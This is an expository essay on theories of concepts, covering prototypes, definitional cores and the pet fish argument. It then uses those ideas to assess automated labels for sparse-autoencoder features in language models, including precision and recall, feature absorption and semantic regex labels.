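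To see why prototypes might need this help, consider a simple way of scoring similarity, which Laurence and Margolis take from the psychologist Amos Tversky:

$$S = \text{shared} - \text{missing} - \text{extra}$$

We score an item's similarity to a prototype by counting the attributes they share, then subtracting those that only the prototype has and those that only the item has. (Tversky's full version also weights these three counts differently.) Suppose the prototypical bird flies, sings, lays eggs, is small, nests in trees and eats insects. A robin has all six attributes and scores 6. In Laurence and Margolis's table, a chicken has only one of these, laying eggs, so it scores 1 − 5 = −4. A bat flies, is small and eats insects, so on these six attributes alone it scores 3 − 3 = 0. Any cutoff low enough to admit the chicken would also admit the bat.

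Adding feathers to the bird prototype would make a chicken match it better and a bat match it worse. But people know that a plucked chicken is still a bird, and that a convincing toy tiger is not a tiger. They treat even the best signs as fallible, so their considered judgments seem to depend on something else, which the two-part theory says is the core.

The identification procedure may not be part of the concept at all. Laurence and Margolis imagine two people who look for different symptoms to tell whether someone has measles. If these methods were part of their concepts, the two would have different concepts and could not really disagree about the symptoms of measles. It seems more natural to say that they share a concept and disagree about the evidence. Armstrong and colleagues also doubted the wider theory, and ended their paper by arguing that lists of attributes are too limited to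 describe concepts in general.

### Mistakes about triangles and 798

If people consult the core when they have time, they should then rarely mistake an even number for an odd one. *The difficulties of executing simple algorithms* (2013), by the psychologist Gary Lupyan, reports that they often do. Educated adults said that many scalene triangles, whose sides all differ in length, were not triangles, and some classified 798 as odd. They made these errors with and without time pressure, even when they could state the definition in full.

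The participants knew that only the last digit matters, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison, where Lupyan did the research. But two of the three digits in 798 are odd, so the number looks mostly odd. Lupyan suggests that human brains are not well equipped for problems that depend purely on rules. A sizeable minority also believed that 400 is more even than 798, which is hard to reconcile with the unanimous answers that Armstrong and colleagues received.

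Lupyan's results count against the idea that people sort quickly by prototype and then rely on the definition, because resemblance seems to influence careful judgments too. The results are still compatible with the idea that the definition determines who is right. 798 is even whatever anyone says, which is why we can call the answers errors. But when a student changes her mind about bookends, we cannot say which answer was the error.

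Typicality can also change while the definition stays the same. Walkington, Cooper and colleagues (2018), in *Middle School Students' and Mathematicians' Judgments of Mathematical Typicality*, asked people to rate how common numbers and shapes are in everyday life, and how likely it is that something true of one is true of others of its kind. An equilateral triangle is familiar, but it is a poor guide to triangles in general because it has many special properties, such as three equal angles. Mathematicians distinguished the two kinds of typicality, while middle school students mostly gave similar ratings for both.

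### Does "furniture" have a core?

A core is easy to state for "even number" and "grandmother" because both have definitions. For most everyday words, the two-part theory has the same problem that defeated the definitional theory. Laurence and Margolis note that adding a prototype to a definition does not help if nobody can find the definition.

In earlier work described in *Two Kinds of Feature?*, Barr and Caplan (1985) asked people to choose the attributes that define various categories. People agreed as much about artefacts, such as furniture and tools, as about natural categories, such as fruit and trees. But when they had to name members of the categories, they agreed less about the artefacts. They seemed to share an idea of what furniture is, which looks a little like a core, even though they agreed less about which things are furniture.

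Barr and Caplan explain this by distinguishing attributes that a thing has by itself, such as a dog's fur, from those it has only in relation to something else, such as clothing's use in covering people. Most of the attributes that people chose for artefacts were of the second kind, which are easy to qualify with "sometimes". It would be strange to say that sparrows sometimes hatch from eggs, but we can say that a sled is sometimes used for transport. If a vehicle is something people use for transport, whether a sled counts as one depends on how often people must use it that way.

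To test the idea, Barr and Caplan showed students and schoolchildren sentences such as "Apples are fruit" and timed their answers. The items were birds, fruit and two kinds of artefact, furniture and clothing, at five levels of typicality. People rejected more of the artefacts than of the birds and fruit. The difference was largest among untypical items and almost disappeared among typical ones. Part of it may have arisen because Barr and Caplan could not find enough really poor examples of birds to match the poor examples of furniture. Under their explanation, people should also have been especially slow with untypical artefacts, but people were slower with artefacts at every level of typicality.

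The result still suggests that a core for furniture would probably mention what people use furniture for, like the definition about making a room suitable for living or working in. Such a core might be correct, but it would not settle whether bookends are furniture, whereas the core of "even number" settles every case.

Malt observes that natural kinds seem to have something more like a core than artefacts do. People wonder whether a television is furniture or an appliance because the two categories have no clear boundary between them. But people often do not know necessary and sufficient conditions for natural kinds either, so whatever makes "bird" seem more definite is probably not a definition in their heads. They may defer to biologists about birds, as many do about whales.

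### The goldfish and the combination of concepts

Even if we give up on cores, prototypes are not enough, because people also combine concepts. *Concepts and Categorization* points out that nearly every sentence we read is new to us, and we understand it anyway. The chapter's example is "trout flashlight", an invented phrase that readers can interpret at once, presumably as a flashlight for catching trout. There seems to be no limit to how many new phrases we can understand.

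The usual explanation is compositionality, the principle that a phrase's meaning depends only on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. Someone who knows "black", "cat" and the relevant grammar can understand "black cat" without being taught it. If thought is also compositional and concepts are prototypes, the prototype of a combined concept should follow from the prototypes of its parts.

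Fodor argued that concepts cannot be prototypes, because concepts combine and prototypes don't. The prototype of a pet is something like a dog or a cat, furry and affectionate. The prototype of a fish is something like a trout, grey, medium-sized and wild. But the prototype of a pet fish is small and brightly coloured and lives in a bowl. None of these features appears in either of the other prototypes, so nobody could work out the prototype of a pet fish from them.

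Fodor added that many combined concepts have no prototype. We understand the phrase "grandmother most of whose grandchildren are married to dentists" even though there is no typical example of one, as there may be of a grandmother. Laurence and Margolis point out that some simpler concepts lack prototypes too. Someone who has never read Don DeLillo may not know what his novels are typically like, but can still recognise one in a bookshop by the name on the cover.

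The claims about pets and fish are very plausible, though Laurence and Margolis noted in 1999 that they did not come from an experiment. The premises more open to dispute are that thought must be compositional and that, if it is, prototypes would have to combine compositionally too.

### Attempts to combine prototypes

Early prototype theorists used fuzzy set theory, in which a thing can belong to a set to any degree between 0 and 1. The degree to which it belongs to two sets at once is the lower of its degrees in each. Suppose an apple with stripes is striped to degree 0.8 but is an apple only to degree 0.3, because it is so unusual. The rule makes it a striped apple only to degree 0.3, although it is an excellent example of one. Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith used this example against the theory in 1981. They also considered the category "apple that is not an apple", to which nothing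 should belong. The striped apple is a non-apple to degree 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, so the rule places it in this category to degree 0.3.

Armstrong and colleagues' experiments help to show that the rule goes wrong by treating 0.3 as a degree of membership, when it measures how typical the apple is. A striped apple is completely an apple, just as a goldfish is completely a pet and completely a fish. Once we separate typicality from membership, we can easily say which things are striped apples, but we still have to explain why some are better examples than others.

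Smith, Osherson and two colleagues proposed a better model in 1988. It treats the prototype of an apple as a set of dimensions, such as colour, shape and texture. Each dimension has a weight and a set of votes divided among its possible values. Suppose colour has 25 votes for red and 5 for green. Adding the word "red" moves all 30 votes to red, raises the weight of colour and leaves everything else the same. The model predicted how typical people would find various items as red vegetables, round fruit and so on. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.70 with people's ratings.

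So some prototypes combine, at least roughly. But the model assumes that the added word changes only one dimension. A wooden spoon is usually larger than a metal one and people use it for cooking, so "wooden" affects more than the material. In "pet fish", the word "pet" would have to change the colour, size and home of the fish at once.

Hampton suggested in 1987 that people fill in such details from experience. We know that wooden spoons are large because we have seen them, and we know what pet fish look like because we have seen goldfish. The 1988 team adopted this as a second stage, after the prototypes are combined. Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that phrases would then "work like idioms", whose meanings we have to learn one by one. They also thought that the first stage often produces nothing. For example, they said that nobody has a prototype for pet fish that live in Armenia and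 have recently swallowed their owners.

Laurence and Margolis are not so sure. A fish that has swallowed its owner must be large, so a white shark would be a better example than a goldfish. People can apparently work out some sort of prototype even for a phrase this strange. But they do so by reasoning about what the phrase means, which requires already understanding it.

The philosopher Jesse Prinz, who defends a version of the prototype theory, replied in 2002 that Fodor asks for too much. Prototypes can explain how we understand new phrases as long as they can combine, even if they don't always do so. On Prinz's account, people first search their memory for things that fit both words. If they find none, they combine the two prototypes, then use their other knowledge to remove contradictions and fill gaps. For "pet fish", most of us remember a goldfish, but a person who had never heard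 of goldfish might imagine a tame trout in a tank.

This explains well how people arrive at a prototype for "pet fish", but it explains less well what they have in common when they understand the phrase. The person who imagines the trout and the person who remembers the goldfish are both thinking about pet fish, and can infer that a pet fish is a fish. Fodor pointed out that an idiom does not allow such inferences, since a man who kicked the bucket need not have kicked anything. They share the knowledge that a pet fish is both a pet and a fish, and this knowledge is not a prototype.

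Hampton questions whether ordinary thought is compositional. In his 1988 experiments, people were more willing to call chess "a sport that is also a game" than to call it "a sport". If they had combined the two concepts strictly, anything that qualified as both would also have qualified as a sport. The result suggests that people sometimes build a mixed prototype and compare things with that. But they may just have been making a mistake, as they do about 798.

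Del Pinal (2015), in *The Semantic Architecture of the Faculty of Language*, defends compositionality with evidence about how children learn to speak. He grants that other theories can explain how adults understand new phrases, but argues that most of them predict stages of early learning that children never seem to go through. He also thinks that most words have two kinds of meaning, one that determines what the word applies to and one that doesn't but still matters in some combinations. We might need both to understand a phrase like "fake gun". A fake gun is not a gun, so we have to know what guns look like as well as which things are guns.

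The pet fish argument therefore seriously weakens the claim that a concept is nothing but a prototype. It leaves open whether a prototype is part of a concept or only something that people associate with it. It also gives definitions less support than it may seem to, because the rule that something is a pet fish if it is a pet and a fish works whatever makes something a pet or a fish, even if "pet" and "fish" are atoms with no parts.

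### The theories that remain

Several theories still compete, and they differ on what people store in memory and how they use it. Almost none of them brings back definitions for everyday concepts.

In exemplar theories, a person remembers particular birds rather than a summary of them, and counts a new animal as a bird if it is similar enough to the remembered ones. These memories keep information that a list of common attributes would lose, such as that small birds tend to sing and large ones don't. Exemplar theories also easily explain how someone who remembers a goldfish understands "pet fish", but they explain "31st-century invention" less well because nobody has seen an example.

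On another view, a concept gets its identity from its place in a body of knowledge that works like a scientific theory. People think that a plucked chicken is still a bird because they have some idea of what gives birds feathers and know that plucking doesn't change that. Supporters disagree about what counts as a theory. The psychologist Susan Carey allows only about a dozen, while Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin include almost any body of knowledge. Either way, the knowledge can be incomplete or mistaken, and it doesn't have to give conditions that all and only birds meet.

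Fodor's view that concepts are atoms also survives in a modified form. Laurence and Margolis propose that a concept is an atom linked to several kinds of structure, which could include a prototype. The atom would explain how concepts combine and what they refer to, and the structures would explain how people sort things and draw conclusions. This division is sensible, but it leaves open which links, if any, a person must have in order to possess the concept.

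Machery's *Précis of Doing without Concepts* describes the study of concepts as in disarray. He thinks the theories seem to compete because psychologists assume there is one kind of thing to explain. In his view, a person typically has a prototype of a dog, memories of particular dogs and a rough theory of dogs, and uses them in different tasks. He thinks these have so little in common that psychologists would do better to stop talking about "concepts". Even without accepting that conclusion, we can accept that a person may use a prototype to name the first bird that comes to mind and a theory to decide whether a penguin is a bird.

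## Two features whose labels leave something out

People can use a concept without ever describing it, but researchers can learn very little from a machine feature until someone has described the inputs it fires on. One autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, far more than people can examine by hand, so language models write most of the labels and also score them.

A label that isn't vague can do well in such a test and still leave something out. One feature, for example, fires on the name "Tom", but only after the word "Hello". Another seems to fire on words that begin with S, but it doesn't fire on "short".

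### Writing and scoring a label

Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in 2023. They used GPT-4 to label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. An explainer model writes a short label for a neuron based on passages in which the neuron has high values. A simulator model then uses the label to predict the neuron's value at each word of some passages, without being given the actual values. The method scores the label by how closely the predictions match the actual values.

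Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, use a score of this kind for the features of a sparse autoencoder. For a label $\ell$ it amounts to

$$\text{score}(\ell) = \underset{x}{\text{mean}}\ \operatorname{corr}_t\big(a(x,t),\ \hat a(x,t,\ell)\big)$$

Here $a(x,t)$ is the feature's actual value at word $t$ of passage $x$, and $\hat a(x,t,\ell)$ is the value the simulator predicts from the label. The correlation is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly with the actual values, and close to 0 if the two are unrelated.

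Later researchers have changed the details. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, use labelled features to explain why a detector classifies a text as written by a language model. For each feature, they sort documents by the highest value the feature reaches in them. They then give a language model excerpts from ten documents across this range, with brackets around the words on which the feature is most active, and have it write a label of at most 20 words. To test the label, they give the same model the label and 50 documents and have it predict which part of the range each document came from. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the documents' actual positions. One of the resulting labels is "the word 'thorough'", and that word is much more common in peer reviews written by a language model than in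 those written by people.

*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler test, in which a model reads a label and sorts passages by whether the feature fires on them. In another, the model sees passages with some words marked and judges whether those words made the feature fire. The non-firing passages in the sorting test are a random sample of text, which makes some bad labels look good.

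Labels still often score poorly. Li and colleagues tested labels from Neuronpedia, a public website of features, for the model Llama 3.1 8B. The average score was 43 out of 100, or a correlation of about 0.43. We can't tell from a low score whether the label is bad, the feature has no pattern that anyone could describe, or the simulator misapplied a good label.

### Precision and recall

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, gave the labels from OpenAI their first strict test. They read each label as a claim that the neuron fires on all and only the inputs that fit it. Like a definition, such a claim can be too broad or too narrow, and Huang and colleagues measured the two failures separately:

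$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{inputs that fit the label and make the neuron fire}}{\text{all inputs that fit the label}}$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{inputs that fit the label and make the neuron fire}}{\text{all inputs that make the neuron fire}}$$

Suppose 20 test sentences fit the label "days of the week" and the neuron fires on 12 of them. The precision is 12/20, or 0.6. If the neuron also fires on four sentences that mention no day, it fires on 16 altogether, and the recall is 12/16, or 0.75. Low precision means the label is too broad, and low recall means it is too narrow. Researchers often combine the two in a single number, F1, which is twice their product divided by their sum, or 0.67 in this example.

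Huang and colleagues chose 300 labels at random from the roughly 1,700 that had scored at least 0.8 in the original test. To measure precision, they had a language model list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and put each one in a sentence. To measure recall, they searched a large collection of text for places where the neuron fired and had the model judge whether each one fitted the label. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on a sentence about Wednesday but not on one about Thursday.

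Huang and colleagues removed ambiguous sentences from the test, so borderline cases do not explain these errors. The errors may be partly due to testing neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things. No short label could describe such a neuron well, so the error rate may be lower for the features of a sparse autoencoder.

The original scores were also almost no help in identifying which of the 300 labels were accurate, since the correlation between a label's original score and its F1 was −0.1. All 300 labels had high scores that varied little, so the low correlation is weaker evidence against the scores than it would otherwise be. But it does show that labels with a score above 0.8 can be wrong about a large share of their instances.

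### A feature that fires on "Tom" after "Hello"

Dugan and colleagues imagine a feature that fires on the name "Tom", but only when the previous word is "Hello". If every Tom in the data follows "Hello", the labelling model will probably write something like "the name Tom", because the brackets in the excerpts are around "Tom" and no excerpt shows that the greeting matters. The label will then get a perfect score, because the test documents come from the same data.

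A label can do almost as well when the data contain plenty of evidence against it. In a hypothetical collection of 10 million passages, 10,000 contain the name "Tom" once, and in 400 of these the name follows "Hello". The feature fires only on those 400. Every passage on which it fires fits the label "the name Tom", so recall is 100 per cent. But it fires on only 400 of the 10,000 passages that fit the label, so precision is 4 per cent and F1 is 0.08.

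Suppose we test the label on 50 passages on which the feature fires and 50 random passages on which it doesn't. The other 9,600 Toms are spread over nearly 10 million passages, so only about one passage in a thousand contains one. In about 95% of such tests, none of the 50 random passages will contain a Tom, and a model that relies on the label will sort all 100 passages correctly. In most of the remaining tests, it will make one mistake.

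The simulator's word-by-word predictions would expose the fault only in a passage where a name also appears outside a greeting. In the seven-word sentence "Hello Tom, she said, and Tom waved," the feature fires on the first "Tom", but the label leads the simulator to predict the same value for both, so the correlation is about 0.65. The correlation is 1 in a sentence that contains only the greeting, and the passages where the feature fires may have no names outside greetings.

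Huang and colleagues had made the same argument about a neuron that fires on "2000" but is labeled "years 2000 and 2001". The original test used only ten passages, five with the neuron's highest values and five chosen at random, and random passages rarely contain "2001". Their method starts with things that fit the label, so about half of the test sentences would contain "2001" and the fault would be obvious. The same method would produce 20 sentences about people called Tom, and the feature would fire on hardly any of them.

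If someone learns the word "game" from Wittgenstein's examples and then misapplies it, another person will usually correct him, but a labelling model shown only greetings gets no such correction. Dugan and colleagues suggest giving the model harder negative examples, such as a "Tom" that does not make the feature fire.

They also tried to find out how common the problem is by asking language models to turn the labels of some of their features into regular expressions. These are formulas for finding strings of characters in a text, which a program can apply without having to interpret them. About half of the labels were nearly perfect, with an F1 of at least 99.5 per cent. The rest were too broad to varying degrees, with recall higher than precision.

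Dugan and colleagues call this check informal and do not say how many features it covered. It also suits some features better than others. A regular expression can find the word "thorough" or an opening square bracket, but nobody could write a good one for "protests or actions of dissent". So the result is good evidence that some labels are almost exactly right, but not that half of all labels are.

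In another experiment, they had a language model rewrite documents to remove whatever a label described, and compared the change in the detector's verdict with the change they would expect if the feature had stopped firing. For peer reviews the two agreed well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.81. But this doesn't show that the labels are precise, because a label that is too broad could also pass. Removing every Tom from a document also removes the Toms that follow "Hello".

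The label is perfectly crisp, since anyone can tell whether a passage contains the name "Tom". But it is wrong about 96 per cent of the passages that fit it, and adding "after 'Hello'" would fully correct it.

### A feature that misses "short"

The other case is harder to correct. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) chose a concept with an exact definition, a word beginning with a given letter, so that they could check every answer. They studied Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. For comparison, they trained a probe for each letter, which is a simple classifier that works directly on the model's activations, without an autoencoder.

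In one autoencoder, feature 6510 looked like a detector of words beginning with S. Its F1 was 0.81, and it fired on most of the S words examined. It did not fire on "short", although the model can spell the word and the probe classified it correctly. Instead, a more specific feature fired, number 1085, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants of the word.

Chanin and colleagues then looked for the feature the model uses to identify "short" as starting with S. They set one feature at a time to zero and measured how much the model's preference for the right letter fell. Feature 1085, the feature for "short", had by far the largest effect. But after they removed the part of it that pointed in the probe's "starts with S" direction, setting it to zero made little difference. So the feature for "short" was supplying the first-letter information that the feature for S normally supplies.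 They call this feature absorption.

It happens because the training penalises activity. Let $s$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $w$ the direction for the word "short", and suppose that the two are perpendicular and have length 1. When the model reads "short", its activations contain $s + w$. An autoencoder can rebuild this sum in two ways:

$$1\cdot s + 1\cdot w \qquad \text{or} \qquad \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{s+w}{\sqrt{2}}$$

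On the left, the features for S and "short" both fire with a value of 1, so the total activity is 2. On the right, the feature for "short" points halfway between the two directions and fires alone, with a value of about 1.41. Both rebuild the activations perfectly, but the one on the right has the smaller penalty. In a top-k autoencoder, it would leave room for another feature.

The encoder must also stop the feature for S from firing on "short", which it can do by giving that feature the weights $s - w$. The result is 1 on other S words, but 1 − 1 = 0 on "short". This loses no accuracy, because "short" always begins with S. If $w$ sometimes occurred without $s$, the combined feature would add an S where there was none.

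Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data. They made four features that occurred independently, and an autoencoder recovered all four. They then changed the data so that one feature occurred only when another, more general one did. The unit for the general feature stopped firing whenever the specific one was present, while the units for the other two features were unaffected. The general feature occurred in 25 per cent of inputs and the specific one in 5 per cent, so the unit missed a fifth of the inputs that contained the general feature.

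To measure absorption in real autoencoders, they counted the words that the probe classified correctly but on which the features for that letter did not fire. A word counted as absorbed if one other feature clearly supplied its first letter. The absorption rate is

$$\frac{\text{absorbed words}}{\text{words that the probe classifies correctly}}$$

They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published. The rate was higher in autoencoders with more features and in those where fewer features fired at a time. The measured rate is probably too low, because it leaves out words on which the main feature fires weakly and words for which several other features together supply the first letter.

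They describe the problem as low recall because they ask how many of the S words a feature fires on. Here, recall and precision describe the label, so the same fault is low precision, because "short" fits the label "starts with S" but the feature doesn't fire on it. The label is therefore too broad, like the label for "Tom".

We could make the label accurate by adding "except 'short'" and the other missing words. But these exceptions have nothing in common except that other features have absorbed them, and another autoencoder for the same model might have different ones. Smith and Medin's objection to disjunctive definitions applies here, because we can make any label fit by adding exceptions one by one.

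A concept can also split harmlessly between features. In another autoencoder, Chanin and colleagues found one feature for words beginning with a small "l" and another for words beginning with a capital "L". Each has a short, accurate label, and a researcher who wants all the L words can combine the two. Feature 6510 is a problem because no such label describes where it stops.

Feature 6510 does not activate on "short", but Gemma still identifies the word's first letter correctly, unlike Lupyan's participants who classified 798 as odd and so gave the wrong answer themselves. A researcher who used the feature to detect when the model was processing an S word would wrongly conclude that it was not processing one when it read "short".

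### Absorption in newer autoencoders

Absorption still happens. One of the researchers who tested Kim and colleagues' tool in 2026 found a feature that seemed to fire on every word beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", except "state". Another feature fired only on "state". Each label seemed accurate on its own, and he saw the problem only when he compared the two features.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) compared six autoencoder designs, some of which aim to arrange features from general to specific. If one feature stands for tennis and another for tennis rackets, the tennis feature should fire whenever the racket feature does. The researchers found that absorption still regularly broke this rule.

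Matryoshka autoencoders, a newer group of designs, reduce the problem. They require smaller versions of the autoencoder, nested inside the full one, to rebuild the activations too, which encourages general features to keep firing on specific cases. But Grandien and colleagues found a weaker form of absorption in these designs. The tennis feature may fire on a picture of a racket, but more weakly when the racket feature fires strongly. One design with a built-in hierarchy made general and specific features fire together reliably, but many of its groupings made no sense.

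Grandien and colleagues used autoencoders for images, so their results might not carry over to text. But autoencoders for images and text share the cause that Chanin and colleagues identified, which is a penalty on activity combined with concepts that include other concepts. Grandien and colleagues suggest that an autoencoder in which more features fire at once might be more useful, even if it looks less tidy.

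Soft absorption also makes a feature's values harder to interpret. The tennis feature can have a low value on a picture of a racket even when the picture is an excellent example of tennis, because the racket feature already represents most of the tennis content.

### Four things that can be wrong

A low score can have several causes, which need different remedies. The error analyses of 2025 and 2026 classify failures in different ways, but most of the failures they describe fit the first three rows of this table. The last row comes from Huang and colleagues' discussion of wording.

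| What is wrong | How it shows | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The feature has no coherent pattern | People who have seen many examples cannot predict where it will fire | A better autoencoder |
| The label is false | Low precision and low recall | A different label |
| The label is too broad or too narrow | Low precision if too broad, low recall if too narrow | A condition more or less |
| The label is vague | Careful readers disagree about what fits it | Clearer wording |

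A feature's most serious fault is having no pattern, because then no label can be right. In Kim and colleagues' study, three interpretability researchers each classified by hand about a hundred of the 16,384 features of an autoencoder for the model Gemma 2 9B, and a computer program extended each researcher's judgments to the rest. In the resulting classifications, between 43 and 46 per cent of the features had no coherent pattern, and about half had good labels.

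Those shares are very rough. Kim and colleagues checked their own judgments and the program's against 233 features that one of them had classified more slowly with the help of a language model. On a scale from 0 to 1, their own judgments scored between 0.60 and 0.65, but the program's scored less than 0.30. Only 18 to 24 per cent of the features they classified by hand had no pattern, although they had not chosen those features at random either.

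The finding about automatic scores is more useful. When Kim and colleagues replaced the researchers with a rule based on scores, the rule classified 58 per cent of the features without a pattern as having good labels. This is not very surprising, because a language model prompted to describe what some passages have in common will usually produce a description, and another language model may easily distinguish those passages from random text.

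"Game" has a coherent pattern even if Wittgenstein was right that games have nothing relevant in common, because people who have learned the word from examples mostly agree on whether something new is a game. Likewise, a feature has a pattern if people can predict where it will fire after seeing enough examples, even if nobody can put the pattern into words. We should also look carefully before deciding that a feature has no pattern. Grandien and colleagues found a feature that grouped swimming pools with billiard tables, which makes no sense until one thinks of the word "pool".

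A label is false if it describes something other than what the feature responds to. Suppose a feature fires on words containing the letters "port", and the excerpts happen to include "port", "export" and "transport". A labelling model might label it "shipping and trade". But the feature would not fire on "cargo", and it would fire on "support". Kim and colleagues have a category for labels that miss a shared string of letters, and another for labels that miss a shared topic or tone. Together these categories covered 5 to 9 per cent of the features, though the three researchers disagreed about how many belonged in each.

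A false label can fit every excerpt that the labelling model saw, just as every bachelor might have a bare ring finger. It fails only on new examples. When Huang and colleagues assigned labels to randomly chosen neurons, the average F1 was 0.00. The real labels averaged 0.56, so most of them were related to their neurons.

A common complaint about feature labels is that they are too broad. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, describe a feature with the Neuronpedia label "English negative contractions using 'n't'". When they tested it on new sentences, it fired on "can't" but not on "won't" or "don't". In their method, a language model proposes several labels, writes sentences to test each one, and revises the labels after seeing the feature's values.

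They scored labels by writing new text from each label and checking whether the feature fired. Their labels scored higher than Neuronpedia's in all twelve layers they examined, across three models. In one layer the score rose from 0.12 to 0.67. The size of the overall improvement is uncertain because they used only ten features per layer. The results suggest that many labels are too broad because the labelling model could not test them.

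It can be hard to tell whether a label is too broad or false. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) discusses a feature that fires strongly on text about Dart, a programming language. Neuronpedia's label was "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". A language model used this label to write a passage about a web page, and the feature's value on it was 0. On a passage written from a label that mentioned Dart, the value was 135.5. Passages about Dart do fit Neuronpedia's label, so the label seems too broad. But a single passage about a web page doesn't tell us how much of the label is wrong.

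The last fault in the table is vagueness, and Huang and colleagues give examples of it. More than 30 per cent of the labels from OpenAI contained the words "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". That label has no clear boundary, so it is unclear whether it covers mozzarella or lasagne. Another label, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", has two possible boundaries, both clear, because it could be read as including question marks or excluding them.

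Only this fault resembles the vagueness of "furniture". Someone deciding whether lasagne is a food related to pizza may give a different answer next month, just as a student might about whether bookends are furniture. But "won't" is clearly a negative contraction, and "short" clearly begins with S. A label that gets these cases wrong misdescribes the feature, and the lack of definitions for most human concepts doesn't excuse it.

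Vagueness can also hide the other faults. Whether or not the pizza feature fires on a passage about lasagne, a defender of the label can decide afterwards whether lasagne is related closely enough to pizza to count. A researcher in Kim and colleagues' study first rejected the label "missing" for a feature because few of the examples seemed to match. He accepted it after noticing phrases such as "citation omitted". He may have been right, but Kim and colleagues suspect that reading the label before the examples had influenced him.

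## "Semantic regexes": labels in a precise language

One way to keep vague phrases such as "related to" out of feature labels is to make the labelling model write in a language that doesn't contain them. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple and MIT presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, introduces such a language. It is the clearest attempt so far to give feature labels the precision their critics want. A semantic regex combines ordinary regular expressions, or regexes, with parts that depend on what words mean.

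### The parts of the language

| Part | Example | What it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol | `[:symbol color:]` | The exact string "color" |
| Lexeme | `[:lexeme color:]` | Forms of the word, such as "colors" and "coloring" |
| Field | `[:field color:]` | Members of the category, such as "red" and "blue" |
| Context | `@{:context politics:}([:field color:])` | "Green" in "Green Party", but not in "green apple" |
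| Sequence | `[:field color:][:symbol and:][:field color:]` | "black and white" |
| Optional part | `[:symbol a:][:field color:]?[:field flower:]` | "a red rose" and "a daisy" |

A vertical bar between two parts means that either can match. Boggust and colleagues made this list by looking through thousands of features on Neuronpedia. They added a part to the language when it captured a recurring pattern, and stopped when they could describe every feature they looked at.

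Suppose a feature fires on "Warren" in "Senator Warren". The narrowest label is `[:symbol Senator Warren:]`, which fits only that phrase. If the feature also fires on "Senator Sanders", we can replace the name with a category and write `[:symbol Senator:][:field last name:]`. This still excludes "President Lincoln" and "Mayor Khan". If the feature fires on those too, the first part must become a category as well:

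`[:field political title:][:field last name:]`

Boggust and colleagues give this as the label for a politician's surname after a title. We could add `[:field first name:]?` in the middle to also match "Senator Elizabeth Warren", or restrict the whole label to the context of American politics to exclude "Chancellor Merkel". Each change is a separate claim about the feature that we can test with a few sentences.

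The regex label loses some detail, because it matches the title and surname together and doesn't show which of them the feature fires on. In plain English, we can specify that the feature fires on a surname that follows a title.

The language can exactly describe the inputs of the feature that fires on "Tom" after "Hello", as `[:symbol Hello:][:symbol Tom:]`. But the labelling model is given only ten texts, all of which make the feature fire, so its label could still leave out the greeting. The feature that doesn't fire on "short" is harder to label, because the language has no way to write "except". We would have to put the exception inside a field, as in `[:field words beginning with S other than "short":]`, which is just an English label in brackets.

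### The comparison with plain English

Boggust and colleagues compared their labels with those from two established methods that use ordinary English. In the token-act-pair method, which follows the original OpenAI work, the labelling model is given five texts with the feature's value beside every word. In the max-acts method, it is given twenty texts with markers around the most active words. The regex method also uses markers, and adds a short explanation of the language and four worked examples. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote all the labels and also evaluated them.

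The features came from the small version of GPT-2 and from two sets of autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, one with about 16,000 features per layer and one with about 65,000. The researchers tested 100 features per layer in each set, using six measures. For clarity, a model writes new texts from the label, and the score depends on whether the feature has higher values on them than on random texts. For detection, fuzzing, responsiveness and purity, a model judges whether existing texts fit the label. Faithfulness tests whether the label fits what the language model writes when the researchers force the feature to be active. These are the average scores over the three sets of features:

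| Measure | Token-act-pair | Max-acts | Semantic regex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Detection | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Fuzzing | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Responsiveness | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Purity | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Faithfulness | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.34 |

Boggust and colleagues' conclusion that semantic regexes are as accurate as natural language is generous. The regexes match max-acts on clarity but do worse on the other five measures, and on purity and faithfulness they also do worse than the older method. The researchers tested statistically whether the regexes fell short by less than 5 per cent. The regexes passed on clarity for all three sets, but on detection only for GPT-2 and on responsiveness only for the larger Gemma set.

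The gap does not seem to be an accident of sampling. Boggust and colleagues' results page covers about 26,000 regexes for the smaller Gemma set, and their average purity is 0.58, against 0.78 for max-acts. The gap also remained when a larger, stronger model, GPT-4o, wrote and judged labels for 520 GPT-2 features, with purity of 0.74 for the regexes and 0.86 for max-acts.

The regexes are roughly as accurate as plain English, though somewhat worse on most measures. That is still respectable for a language the models learned from a page of instructions. Boggust and colleagues report that the models made grammatical mistakes, such as misreading one of the basic parts, both when writing labels and when judging them. Some of the gap may come from unfamiliarity, and a model trained on the language might close it.

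### Shorter and more consistent labels

The regexes are shorter, with a median length of 41 characters, compared with 139 for max-acts and 55 for token-act-pair. In one case, `[:symbol 54:]` replaced a sentence about the sequence 54 "indicating a year, time, or numeric reference frequently associated with events". Part of the difference comes from the instructions, which are to write the simplest label with the fewest components in the regex method, but an explanation that "thoroughly encapsulates" the patterns in max-acts. Requesting short English labels might have achieved much of the same reduction in length.

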